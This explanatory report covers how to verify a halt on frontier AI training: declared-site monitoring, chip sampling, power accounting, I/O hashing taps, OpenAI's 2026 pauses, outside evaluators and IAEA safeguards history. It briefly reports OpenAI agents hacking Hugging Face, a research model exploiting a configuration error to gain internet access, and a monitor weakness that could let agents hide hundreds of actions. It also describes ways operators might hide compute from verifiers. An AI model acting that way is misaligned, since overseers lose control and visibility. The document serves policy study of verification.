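# Verifying a halt on AI training: watching known sites and searching for hidden ones

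## What a verifier must establish under each kind of halt

A halt on AI training is an agreed or ordered stop to training models above a stated size or capability. Verifying a halt means collecting evidence that gives one party good reason to believe that another is complying. Most proposals for halts come from people who think more capable systems could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, or could escape human control. Verification also matters to governments because a state that stops training while a rival secretly continues may fall behind without becoming any safer.

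How hard a halt is to verify depends on who has agreed to it. When one company halts, the verifier mostly watches data centers whose locations it already knows, but when everyone halts, it must also be confident that nobody is running a data center it doesn't know about.

### Training runs, chips and clusters

Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. A training run may build a new model from scratch or further adjust an existing one. Inference is using a finished model, for example to answer questions or write code. A halt can stop large training runs and let inference continue. The same chips can do both, so a busy data center is not in itself evidence of a violation.

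AI chips are processors specialized for the arithmetic that training and inference consist of. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it used. They measure the capacity of a group of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second at peak. Time connects the two units:

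total FLOP = number of H100e × 9.9 × 10^14 × share of peak speed achieved × running time in seconds

A thousand H100e running at 40% of peak for 90 days perform about 3 × 10^24 operations, and five hundred would take 180 days to do the same. A limit written in FLOP therefore doesn't correspond to a single cluster size, so a verifier has to consider how long a hidden cluster could run as well as how big it is.

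A cluster is a set of chips under one controller, and a data center is a facility that houses one or more clusters. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, distinguish the two because a known data center can contain an unreported cluster. They count chips spread over many places as one cluster if a single entity controls them. Their analysis covers only large-scale use, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months.

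### Two halts, two claims

A single-developer halt binds only the company whose model crossed the agreed danger line. The verifier must establish that the company is not training at its known sites, which are its own data centers and the ones where it rents capacity. The verifier checks each site on this list and is then finished until the next round. The list may be incomplete, because the company could rent chips without reporting it. But a cluster owned and used by others is not a violation, however large, because the halt does not bind them.

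That is also the main argument for going further. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) guessed that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together, without enforcement elsewhere, they thought the next actor would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up. Both estimates date from late 2025, and such gaps can change quickly, but the argument holds as long as some competitor is close behind.

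A worldwide halt binds every developer and every state taking part, with the aim that no one trains frontier models. The verifier must still watch the known sites, but it must also establish that no undeclared training site exists anywhere. No single observation can prove this, although one confirmed sighting of a hidden cluster would disprove it. A satellite image of an empty field, for example, rules out a cluster only in that field on that day. The verifier therefore has to rely on searches that found nothing, and such a search is evidence only if it would probably have found a cluster that was there.

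A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let p be the verifier's initial probability that a hidden cluster of a certain size exists, and d the chance that the search would find such a cluster. After an empty search, the probability falls to

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If p is 20%, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the search would find such a cluster nine times in ten, an empty result lowers the probability that one exists to about 2.4%. If the search would find it half the time, the probability falls only to 11%. If the methods cannot detect clusters of that size, it stays at 20% no matter how long the verifier looks. Baker and colleagues accept that a verifier will never be completely certain and suggest that 90% confidence might be enough. The detection probability, d, is hard to measure because the data centers available for testing a search method are mostly ones that nobody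 tried to hide.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) makes a similar division based on who might cheat. Established AI companies are known to the authorities, so verifying their compliance means agreeing on monitors and inspections. A covert state project may be competent at security and have secret data centers, and the main difficulty is learning that it exists. A third group, rogue academics and others with few resources, is also hard to find, but Scher expects them to make slow progress, if any, unless they discover a new way of building AI.

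### Dividing up the work

Baker and colleagues build their scheme on declarations. Owners and users of large clusters report, in confidence, what they own and what they run on it. The verifier then has two jobs: to check that the declared uses comply with the rules, and to check that there are no undeclared uses. Each splits again, which gives four subgoals:

- The declared uses really happened as the operator described them.
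- Those uses, accurately described, obey the rules.
- Nobody is making undeclared use of known clusters.
- There are no undeclared clusters, whether inside known data centers or standing on their own.

If all four hold, it follows that no one has used AI chips on a large scale to break the rules. The scheme tracks chips because the other inputs to AI are worse evidence. Electricity has many other uses, and data and algorithms take up almost no physical space.

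A violator needs to get past only one of these checks, and a sensible one will pick the weakest. The chance of catching a violation is therefore roughly the chance that the weakest check catches it, and excellent monitoring of known sites does not make up for a poor search for unknown ones. Baker and colleagues add that someone could combine a small violation at a declared site with a small undeclared cluster, each below the size that the verifier looks for. They propose setting the limit for each check below the overall limit, for instance at half of it.

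They also point out that a verifier with a narrower claim to check can skip or simplify some subgoals. A halt by a single developer is a narrower claim, so the first three subgoals apply at the company's own sites, and the last covers only clusters that the company secretly owns or rents. Under a worldwide halt, the last subgoal applies in full.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, begin from the principle that wherever enough computing capacity exists to violate an agreement, that capacity must be under control. They derive three sub-problems. Preventing escape means that no monitored site breaks the agreement. Preventing uncontrolled acquisition means that newly made chips all go to monitored sites. Detecting hidden capacity means finding the chips that already exist and that nobody declared. The two schemes match up roughly like this:

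| Baker and colleagues | Koopmanschap and Barten | Scope in a single-developer halt | Scope in a worldwide halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared uses are accurate and obey the rules | Preventing escape | The company's sites | Every declared site |
| Known clusters have no undeclared uses | Preventing escape | The company's sites | Every declared site |
| No undeclared clusters exist | Preventing uncontrolled acquisition (new chips); detecting hidden capacity (existing chips) | Clusters the company controls | The whole world |

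Koopmanschap and Barten add a distinction between new and existing chips. If the verifier can follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, hidden capacity cannot grow after the agreement begins. The verifier then has to search only for a fixed stock of older chips, which wear out. If new chips are diverted to hidden sites, the verifier has to keep searching indefinitely.

Koopmanschap and Barten also sorted the measures in eight published proposals into their three groups, and found that preventing escape gets the most attention. They list 15 kinds of measure against escape, 11 against uncontrolled acquisition and 8 for detection. By their count, two of the eight proposals have no detection measures. The exact numbers shouldn't carry much weight, because they depend on how the measures are grouped. For example, Koopmanschap and Barten count challenge inspections (short-notice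 visits to places that the verifier suspects) as a measure against escape, but such visits can also help find undeclared sites. Moving that entry to another group would narrow the gap, but escape would still have the most measures.

The imbalance matters because, on their analysis, detection is the first of the three to fail as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks. The other two concern chips already known to exist, and a verifier can keep watching a known chip whatever the size of the cluster around it. A smaller hidden site gives off weaker signals, and more ordinary buildings resemble it. They do not conclude that researchers should put all their effort into detection, since progress there may be harder to make than on the other two.

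### A worldwide halt on paper

The fullest proposal for a worldwide halt is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. It is meant to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks, until there is a safe way to do so. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last decades.

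Under the draft, the United States and China lead as the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and each can veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the system day to day. The draft also supports separate verification by each country, so neither has to rely on the technical body's findings. This includes verification by national technical means, such as satellites and other remote collection that need no consent from the state observed. The aim is for nearly all other states to join. Those that stay out would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them, and could face sanctions or stronger measures if they tried to build superintelligence.

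The draft bans training runs above a stated number of FLOP and puts a band of smaller runs under supervision. It also restricts research that would make AI more capable or verification harder. Existing AI services and chip production could continue. The research restrictions are probably the most contentious part, and the authors say they would normally oppose them. They include them because better algorithms undo limits on computing. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen threefold each year, so a verifier would have to look for clusters a third as large every year to keep detecting training at the same level of capability.

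Verification would begin with each state gathering every cluster above 16 H100e (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) into declared sites within 120 days. The threshold is 16 partly because a cluster of that size, run efficiently, would need about two years to reach the banned amount of training. Monitors would follow new chips from fabrication to installation, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. At declared sites, the verifier could use inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and repeat runs of declared work. If these did not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

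That last resort works only on chips that somebody has found. Scher and colleagues reject a purely voluntary declaration because each of the two leading powers would assume that the other was holding chips back. They want domestic authorities to track down chips through sales records, mandatory reporting and criminal investigation, with international inspectors watching. They expect little difficulty with large data centers, but concede that the process may not be enough if a government deliberately undermines the search on its own territory. For that case they fall back on intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. The design is most vulnerable here, because a government that wants a secret project also controls the police, the utilities and the customs records that would ordinarily reveal one.

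Other designs face the same difficulty. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The scenario still needed a separate supplement on covert projects.

No verifier can rule out all hidden compute. Scher reports an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work on fewer than 8 H100e, and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Such a cluster is useful for trying out ideas but far too small to train a frontier model in any reasonable time. Whether a worldwide halt can be verified depends on the clusters between that size and the giant data centers that nobody could hide. Each set of search methods has a detection limit, the smallest cluster it finds reliably.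 A hidden cluster below that limit is tolerable if it can't produce anything dangerous, but algorithmic progress keeps lowering the size at which a cluster can. The verifier therefore needs to know how small a hidden training run can be and still matter.

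## Watching known sites when one developer halts

When a halt binds one company, the verifier lists every site and chip the company uses, confirms that the chips are where the list puts them, and checks that each one is either off or doing work the halt allows. Inspectors could do some of this now, but other parts depend on devices that exist only as designs. OpenAI twice stopped some of its own training in 2026, which provides real pauses to try the method on.

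### Listing the sites

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly train on other companies' hardware. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI computing, names Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave among the two developers' cloud suppliers. The verifier can therefore compile the list twice, once from the developer's report and once from its suppliers' contracts and bills, and investigate anything that appears in only one version.

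Public estimates indicate the size of the monitoring job. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers each developer's total computing at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also has pages on single sites: *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) for a campus in Texas, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) for one in Indiana, and *Amazon Madison Mega Site* (2026) and *Amazon Ridgeland* (2026) for two in Mississippi.

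| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| All computing, end of 2025 (90% interval) | 1.74 million H100e (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.19 million H100e (0.84–1.72 million) |
| Largest site, autumn 2026 | Abilene: 1,019,000 H100e, 824 MW of IT power | New Carlisle: 818,000 H100e, 1,037 MW of IT power |
| Owner of the chips there | Oracle | Amazon |
| Sites it may also use | – | Two in Mississippi: 385,000 H100e, 512 MW together |

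IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment alone draws, excluding cooling and other losses. Epoch compares chips by their peak 8-bit speed rather than 16-bit, so its H100e figures may differ slightly from those based on the definition given earlier.

Abilene would account for about 40% of OpenAI's computing if nothing else had changed since December 2025. The rest is spread over an unknown number of sites. OpenAI disclosed a total capacity of 1.9 GW for the end of 2025. The 96 large data centers that Epoch AI covers average about 0.2 GW each, including cooling, so OpenAI would fill nine or ten data centers of that size if it shared none of them. The real number is probably higher, because cloud companies divide their sites among customers and Epoch's list leaves out many smaller sites.

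The list also goes out of date quickly. Abilene had 255,000 H100e in January 2026 and four times that by November. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* lists six more American sites that had no working capacity at the time, with about 8 GW planned in total. Converge Digest lists a 1 GW first phase in Abu Dhabi, where an American regulator could not simply send inspectors.

Some computing is hard to assign to one company. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips to supply its own products, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates that including or excluding such use changes a developer's total by around 10–25%. A halt order would have to specify whether those chips belong on OpenAI's list before anyone could call the list complete.

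### Confirming that the chips are there

Epoch's account of Abilene assumes about 50,000 chips in the first of eight similar buildings, which suggests some 400,000 on the whole campus. Inspectors don't need to look at all of them. They can draw positions at random from the declared inventory, go to those racks, and compare the serial numbers with the delivery records. If a fraction f of the declared chips is missing, the chance that n random checks find at least one gap is

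1 − (1 − f)^n

About 300 checks give a 95% chance of noticing that 1% of the chips are missing. At Abilene, 1% is 4,000 chips, or about 10,000 H100e. Noticing that 400 chips are missing there takes roughly 3,000 checks. The number of checks needed to detect a given percentage hardly depends on the size of the site, but 1% of a larger site is more chips, so detecting the loss of the same number of chips takes a larger sample.

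An inventory of a site's chips is reliable only for the day of the count unless someone then monitors what enters and leaves. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on monitoring between rival states, proposes continuously monitoring the perimeter, everyone who enters or leaves, the equipment they touch inside, and the cabling of the verifier's own devices. Inspectors would check seals and sensors on random visits. The draft treats this physical security as a prerequisite for everything else, because a meter or network device provides no evidence about chips that someone has carried out of the building or connected by another route.

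### Showing that chips are off

A halt is simplest to verify when the chips are switched off. By Epoch's numbers, each chip at Abilene accounts for about 2 kW of IT power, including its share of the server. A thousand chips running in a building where all chips should be off would draw about 2 MW, which stands out against lighting and standby equipment. The verifier needs a meter it trusts on every power feed, cameras or guards to prevent unmetered connections, and occasional visits. It doesn't need to see code or data, which should make this easier for a company to accept than most alternatives.

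The drawback is that the same chips also serve customers. Epoch estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half its computing for research and training and the other half to run products for about a billion users. A halt on training that left those products running could therefore switch off at most about half the chips.

Power meters are less informative at a site that keeps working. According to Epoch, large AI data centers draw 60–80% of their capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance, so a dip in power does not prove that training has stopped. The verifier can still use power readings to estimate how much computing the site did in total, subtract the work that the operator declared, and ask about the difference. This method can't detect undeclared work smaller than the error of the estimate. At Abilene, an illustrative error of 1% corresponds to 8 MW, or about 10,000 H100e,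 which would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40% of peak.

The actual error would probably be larger. Baker and colleagues list predicting how efficiently chips should run, and how much power they should draw, for a given job on a given cluster as an open research problem. Power use also depends on the type of chip. New Carlisle, which uses Amazon's own Trainium2 chips, needs about 1.3 kW per H100e, while Abilene, which uses newer Nvidia chips, needs about 0.8 kW. A verifier with the wrong chip inventory would therefore misinterpret even perfectly accurate power readings.

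### Showing that chips do only permitted work

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued that a cloud company can already use billing records and basic technical data to tell what type of job a customer is running, such as large-scale training or inference, and how much computing it uses, without reading the customer's code. Verifying a halt on training above a stated number of FLOP requires much the same information. The company cannot use this method to determine what data a customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues leave open how reliably a company could classify a job that a customer tried to disguise.

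Their analysis, from early 2024, doesn't dwell on a difficulty created by reinforcement learning (RL), which developers now rely on heavily. In RL, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Generating the attempts is inference, so much of an RL run resembles the service that a developer sells to its customers. A classifier that separates training from inference by traffic or power pattern therefore has fewer differences to detect than it would have had with older methods.

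The cloud company is still a useful witness when only one developer halts. The order doesn't bind it, it has its own records, and it would take a legal risk by lying for a tenant. But it earns money from that tenant, and Heim and colleagues point out that the leading AI firms either own their data centers or have close partnerships with the companies that own them. A prudent verifier would therefore check the cloud company's records against the developer's and against the meters.

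*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a design for a network tap that sits on every data link between a cluster and the outside world and computes a hash of everything that passes. A hash is a short number computed from the data. It changes if anyone alters the data, and nobody can reconstruct the data from it. The verifier receives only the time-stamped hashes, and the operator stores the traffic. Later the verifier can pick some hashes and demand the matching traffic, which the operator feeds into a sealed facility that checks it against the declared work. If the operator has altered or lost the traffic, the hashes won't match.

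An operator might smuggle information past the tap in the timing of packets or in unused fields of their headers. To prevent this, the device re-times the packets and overwrites those fields with random numbers. The operator and the verifier generate the numbers jointly, each committing to its contribution before seeing the other's, so neither can use them to send a message. Passive optical splitters let the operator see every hash that goes to the verifier, which matters because the two sides are unlikely to agree on a chip that both can trust.

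A tap at the edge of a data center is meant to stop the results of a forbidden training run from leaving, though by itself it doesn't prevent the run. The operator could still use the new model inside the building, but its answers to customers would have to pass the tap, and they would not match the declared model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues assume that no other link leaves the site, so this protection is only as good as the physical monitoring.

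The verifier tests for a match by re-running a random sample of the recorded jobs, with the same code and inputs, on hardware it trusts and comparing the results. The sampling formula for chips applies here too, so if 1% of the recorded jobs are false, 300 random checks will probably expose at least one. The working draft on low-trust verification relies on this, and adds that a state or company that wants to cheat in secret must avoid being caught even once.

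Chips don't reproduce a model's output exactly between runs, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest operator could exploit that tolerance. An honest operator will also occasionally produce mismatches because of faulty hardware or software. The draft proposes that both sides agree beforehand on a procedure of increasing disclosure that ends with a finding of either error or cheating. A government that has halted a company under its own laws can require this procedure by court order, but rival states would have to negotiate it.

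The draft also argues that coarse totals, such as the share of computing spent on training, are not enough. That is probably right for the rules it discusses, which cover which models may run and for what purposes. A plain ban on training above a threshold is easier to check, and totals may provide much of the evidence needed at sites where little RL-like work is permitted.

| Tool | State in 2026 | Still missing |
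|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, guards and cameras | Ready | Rights of access |
| Verified power-off | Ready | Trusted meters on every feed |
| Power accounting at working sites | Meters exist | A reliable way to convert power into computing |
| Workload classification by cloud companies | The data exist | Classifiers that withstand disguise |
| Network taps with hashing | Design only | A demonstration device, which Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build in a few months, and hostile testing |
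| Re-running declared work | Research stage | Computers that the verifier can trust on site, and closer reproduction of results |
| Security features inside chips | Some versions are common | Protection against tampering by the chips' owner or maker |

Baker and colleagues expect that operators will be able to get around the technical tools until those tools have been researched much further. They consider whistleblower programs and staff interviews the closest to ready. If a company were halted next month, a verifier could use inspectors, powering off the hardware, supplier records and people willing to talk.

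### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on July 20 OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training. In August, OpenAI announced a wider slowdown. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (RL) training on the latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI also kept its largest planned RL run on hold and stopped some inference in its research clusters, where models could execute code or reach the internet.

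Much of OpenAI's work continued during the pause. It kept doing smaller training runs and evaluations, and it let individual jobs resume as it moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI later wrote that the pause "did not halt all research". The pause did not slow construction either. *Pacing our model development*, an OpenAI newsletter from the same month, announced that the company was joining a data center project of about 8 GW in Ohio.

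Meters and cameras don't record anything that would distinguish the training OpenAI paused from the work it still permitted. OpenAI defined the pause by purpose (models "intended for deployment") and by type of training, rather than by site, number of chips or FLOP. Chips that stopped one kind of RL could switch to permitted work in the same hour and draw the same power. To confirm the pause, an outsider would have needed job records, a way to check them, and a definition of "intended for deployment" that did not depend on asking OpenAI.

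The September pause was broader and shorter. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying it resumed RL training and internal inference on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at about September 20. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident itself to September 2. That may be a misprint, but a verifier would want a record of the hour a halt began.

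The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the restart on October 23. By then training had been running again for 22 days, twice as long as the pause.

These accounts of what stopped and when are based on OpenAI's own statements. The closest outside check was a pilot review of its internal monitoring earlier in the year by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group. They looked for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, rather than confirming that a training run had stopped. They found several, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

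That monitoring system could still be valuable to a verifier. It examines the activity of OpenAI's most capable models whenever they use tools, and staff must pause the activity if they cannot rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates the system's overhead at roughly 20% of the inference computing it monitors. The working draft on low-trust verification assumes that companies would accept verification only if it cost less than 10% of the hardware it covers, and ideally less than 1%. These figures measure different things, but OpenAI's choice suggests that a developer will accept a greater burden than the draft assumes if it is worried enough.

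### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and proposed placing outside evaluators within AI companies. Anthropic has acted on the proposal. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them openly. METR may publish its findings without permission. Anthropic can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

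Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* adds that the evaluators must not hold shares in the company or take funding from it. OpenAI promised a similar arrangement, but the reports from October do not describe any evaluators working there yet.

People with this kind of access would probably notice a large forbidden run, because hundreds of colleagues would know about it and it would show up in schedules, budgets and conversations. But the evaluators use the company's laptops and tools, and their task is to assess risk, not to account for every chip, so they could miss a small run by a closed team. Their access also depends on the company's consent. Anthropic's current safety policy no longer commits it to slow or stop on its own when it cannot give enough assurance about risk, a criticism thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

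A separate METR project shows that an invited outsider can learn a lot about a developer but may be able to share only some of it with the public. For about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, Anthropic gave METR internal data and let it interview staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates.

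In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the full details would have helped others go faster. A government verifier could accept such secrecy as long as it saw everything itself, but rival companies and foreign states would have to trust the evaluators.

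### When watching the list is enough

All of this assumes that the list of sites is complete, which outsiders cannot currently confirm for either developer. Epoch marks Anthropic's use of the two Mississippi sites as speculative, although it has satellite images, permits and press reports for both. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that images may not show who uses a site, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the group's coverage at an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing, across 86 sites. Amazon's billing records could presumably settle the question of the Mississippi sites quickly, so those verifying a halt with legal force would start with much better information than public researchers have.

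Legal force helps less if the developer deliberately keeps a site off the list. It might own chips through another firm, or a supplier might not know who its real customer is. Financial records are the natural place to look for a hidden site, but its cost could be too small to stand out. At Abilene's prices, 10,000 H100e cost about $300 million, or 0.6% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend on computing in 2026. An auditor who looked only at totals would miss this, so they would have to match individual contracts to individual sites. The developer could also divide one run between watched and hidden sites. Developers already spread computing widely in normal practice. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* that Anthropic's main Amazon cluster extends over three states.

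Even a complete list of sites covers only one company. Epoch's median estimates for the five largest American developers at the end of 2025 add up to 6.1 million H100e, of which OpenAI had 28%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI computing lies outside these five developers. During the August pause, PYMNTS ran the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, and METR's measurements of Anthropic's acceleration cover the weeks of the September pause. A halt by a single developer therefore gains only as much time as that developer's lead over its competitors.

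The chips a halted company was using may end up helping its rivals. Oracle owns the hardware at Abilene and would have good reason to find another tenant if OpenAI stopped using it. SpaceX, which built data centers for its own models, already rents some of that capacity to Anthropic and Google. An order to keep the chips switched off would prevent this, but it would have to bind Oracle as well as OpenAI. Without such an order, inspectors could truthfully report that OpenAI had stopped training at Abilene while another company trained its next model in the same buildings.

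## How nuclear inspectors came to search for undeclared sites

A worldwide halt needs a verifier who can show that the list of sites is complete. Nuclear inspectors took on a similar job in the 1990s, after two decades of mostly checking the sites that governments declared. They did so because they had missed a weapons program in a country they were regularly inspecting.

### Correct declarations and complete ones

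Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, almost every state without nuclear weapons promised never to make them. These states must accept safeguards, meaning inspections and measurements by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The template for their safeguards agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153.

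The template covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful nuclear activities, whether or not the state reports it, but inspectors' rights of access are much narrower. On routine inspections they may visit only certain points agreed with the state, usually after giving a day's or a week's notice. If the agency thinks it has too little information, it can seek a special inspection at other locations, but it must first consult the state and get its agreement. If the state refuses and the matter is urgent, the agency's board can demand action.

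The main method is bookkeeping. For each area of a plant, inspectors compare what should be there with what they measure:

book inventory = opening stock + increases − decreases

material unaccounted for = book inventory − measured closing stock

A plant that starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 50 kg should have 90 kg left. If inspectors measure 89.5 kg, they have to judge whether measurement error explains the missing half kilogram. An undeclared plant doesn't enter the calculation, so every declared account could balance while a secret plant ran at full capacity.

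A declaration is correct if what it reports is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. The IAEA (2013) says it has the right and the obligation to verify both. In the scheme Baker and colleagues proposed for AI, the checks on declared data centers mostly test correctness, while the search for undeclared clusters tests completeness.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

For a long time the IAEA concentrated on correctness. A paper for its 1989 general conference described its inspection goals as mainly confirming, on time, that a facility's records were correct. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) collects experts' explanations for this design but warns that they cite little evidence. By these accounts, negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, and thought most states could not build a whole chain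 of nuclear facilities on their own. They also considered broad inspection rights politically unacceptable and knew of no good way for the agency to find hidden sites itself.

Iraq proved the first assumption wrong. It had a safeguards agreement but still came close to making nuclear weapons, working partly in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. According to a timeline by the US Department of Energy (2021), the IAEA uncovered the program in 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War. Baker concludes that the program came to light only because the coalition won. In peacetime, a verifier can't count on the access that a military victory gives.

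At about the same time, the agency's first inspections in North Korea found that the state had processed more plutonium than it claimed, which showed that checking whether a declaration is correct can reveal that it is incomplete. South Africa had dismantled its nuclear weapons program and cooperated with the agency, which learned from this what it would need to verify that a state had no undeclared facilities. According to an IAEA bulletin, the agency cannot effectively check whether a declaration is complete without a high level of cooperation from the state.

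### What the Additional Protocol changed

The IAEA began with powers it already had but had not been using. Where inspectors already had access, they started taking environmental samples by wiping surfaces with a cloth, which a laboratory then checked for particles of nuclear material. From 1992 the agency also asked states to report a new facility as soon as they decided to build it. According to the IAEA, the earlier deadline was 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so a state could legally build most of a plant without reporting it.

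Other measures needed new legal authority. The agency's board approved a template for it in May 1997, the Model Additional Protocol, or INFCIRC/540. A state that adopts the protocol accepts three main changes:

- It declares much more, including uranium mines, factories that make equipment such as centrifuges, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and other buildings on the same site as a nuclear facility.
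- It gives inspectors access to these places, generally at 24 hours' notice.
- It lets them take environmental samples almost anywhere in the country. If the results leave a question open, inspectors can look around and use radiation detectors. A state that is unable to provide access must try to satisfy the agency in some other way, for example at a neighboring location.

The second and third of these resemble the challenge inspections proposed for AI. The wider declarations are useful even when a state lies. Baker points out that a detailed false report is easier to disprove than a vague one, and that a liar may contradict himself. Syria, for example, told the agency that it had bought large amounts of barite, a dense mineral, to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration. Syria also stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed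 the building the agency suspected of being a reactor.

When the agency finds no sign of diverted material or undeclared activity in a state with the protocol, it can conclude that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use, which it calls the "broader conclusion". Nuclear Engineering International reported that in one year the agency drew this conclusion for 74 of the 136 states with both a safeguards agreement and the protocol in force, and was still evaluating the other 62. Another 45 states had safeguards agreements but no protocol, and the agency does not report that such states are free of undeclared facilities. A verifier of an AI halt could likewise publish its degree of confidence for each country instead of issuing one verdict for the world.

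The agency can act without proving that a secret plant exists. Under INFCIRC/153, the board can report a state to the United Nations if inspectors cannot verify that the state has not diverted nuclear material. But Baker finds that in practice the agency seems to save such reports for cases with fairly clear evidence of a serious violation.

### Who found the later sites

Natanz and Fordow, two uranium enrichment plants in Iran, and Al Kibar, a reactor in Syria, are the best-known undeclared sites since Iraq. Inspectors were not the first to find any of them. An Iranian exile group announced Natanz in August 2002, and inspectors visited the following February. The leaders of the United States, France and Britain revealed Fordow in September 2009, a few days after Iran had told the IAEA about it, and American officials said their intelligence agencies had been following the site for years.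 By the American account, satellites had spotted the building at Al Kibar, but analysts needed photographs from the ground and from inside to identify it as a reactor. Israel destroyed the building in 2007, and several years later the IAEA concluded it had "very likely" been a reactor.

So human sources played the leading role at Natanz, at least in public, while intelligence agencies led at the other two sites, using a mix of methods they have only partly disclosed. Baker looks at a wider set of cases and also concludes that tips from national intelligence agencies appear to be irreplaceable, and that the IAEA has no comparably thorough process of its own for finding undeclared facilities. Inspectors add credibility, because other governments have good reason to doubt an accusation from a rival's intelligence agency, but an international inspector can visit the site and publish what the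 samples contain. In Iran, the IAEA investigated three suspect sites, at least some of them because of tips, and found uranium particles at all three that Iran struggled to explain.

As far as the public knows, no state has acquired nuclear weapons while it belonged to the NPT, though North Korea did so after withdrawing. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities under the older agreements without the IAEA noticing. Baker reports no known major failure where the Additional Protocol was also in force, but calls that system "nearly untested" because no state is known to have tried to build or run a secret plant for making nuclear material under it. The main exception is Iran, whose undeclared activities the agency detected.

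One success in one known attempt is weak evidence of how often the system would succeed. The sample is also biased, because it leaves out any attempt that nobody noticed. Baker thinks there are probably few unnoticed attempts, since states that build nuclear weapons usually want others to know and new governments often reveal old secrets. The first reason is weaker for AI, because a state could use a secretly trained model for years, for instance in research or intelligence work, without announcing it.

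### How much, and how soon

The IAEA has to decide how much missing material is worth finding. It calls this amount a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. It also has to decide how fast it must notice a loss. This depends on the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA set out the resulting timeliness goals in its 2001 glossary for states where it had not ruled out undeclared activities:

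| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, fresh | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same | 1 month |
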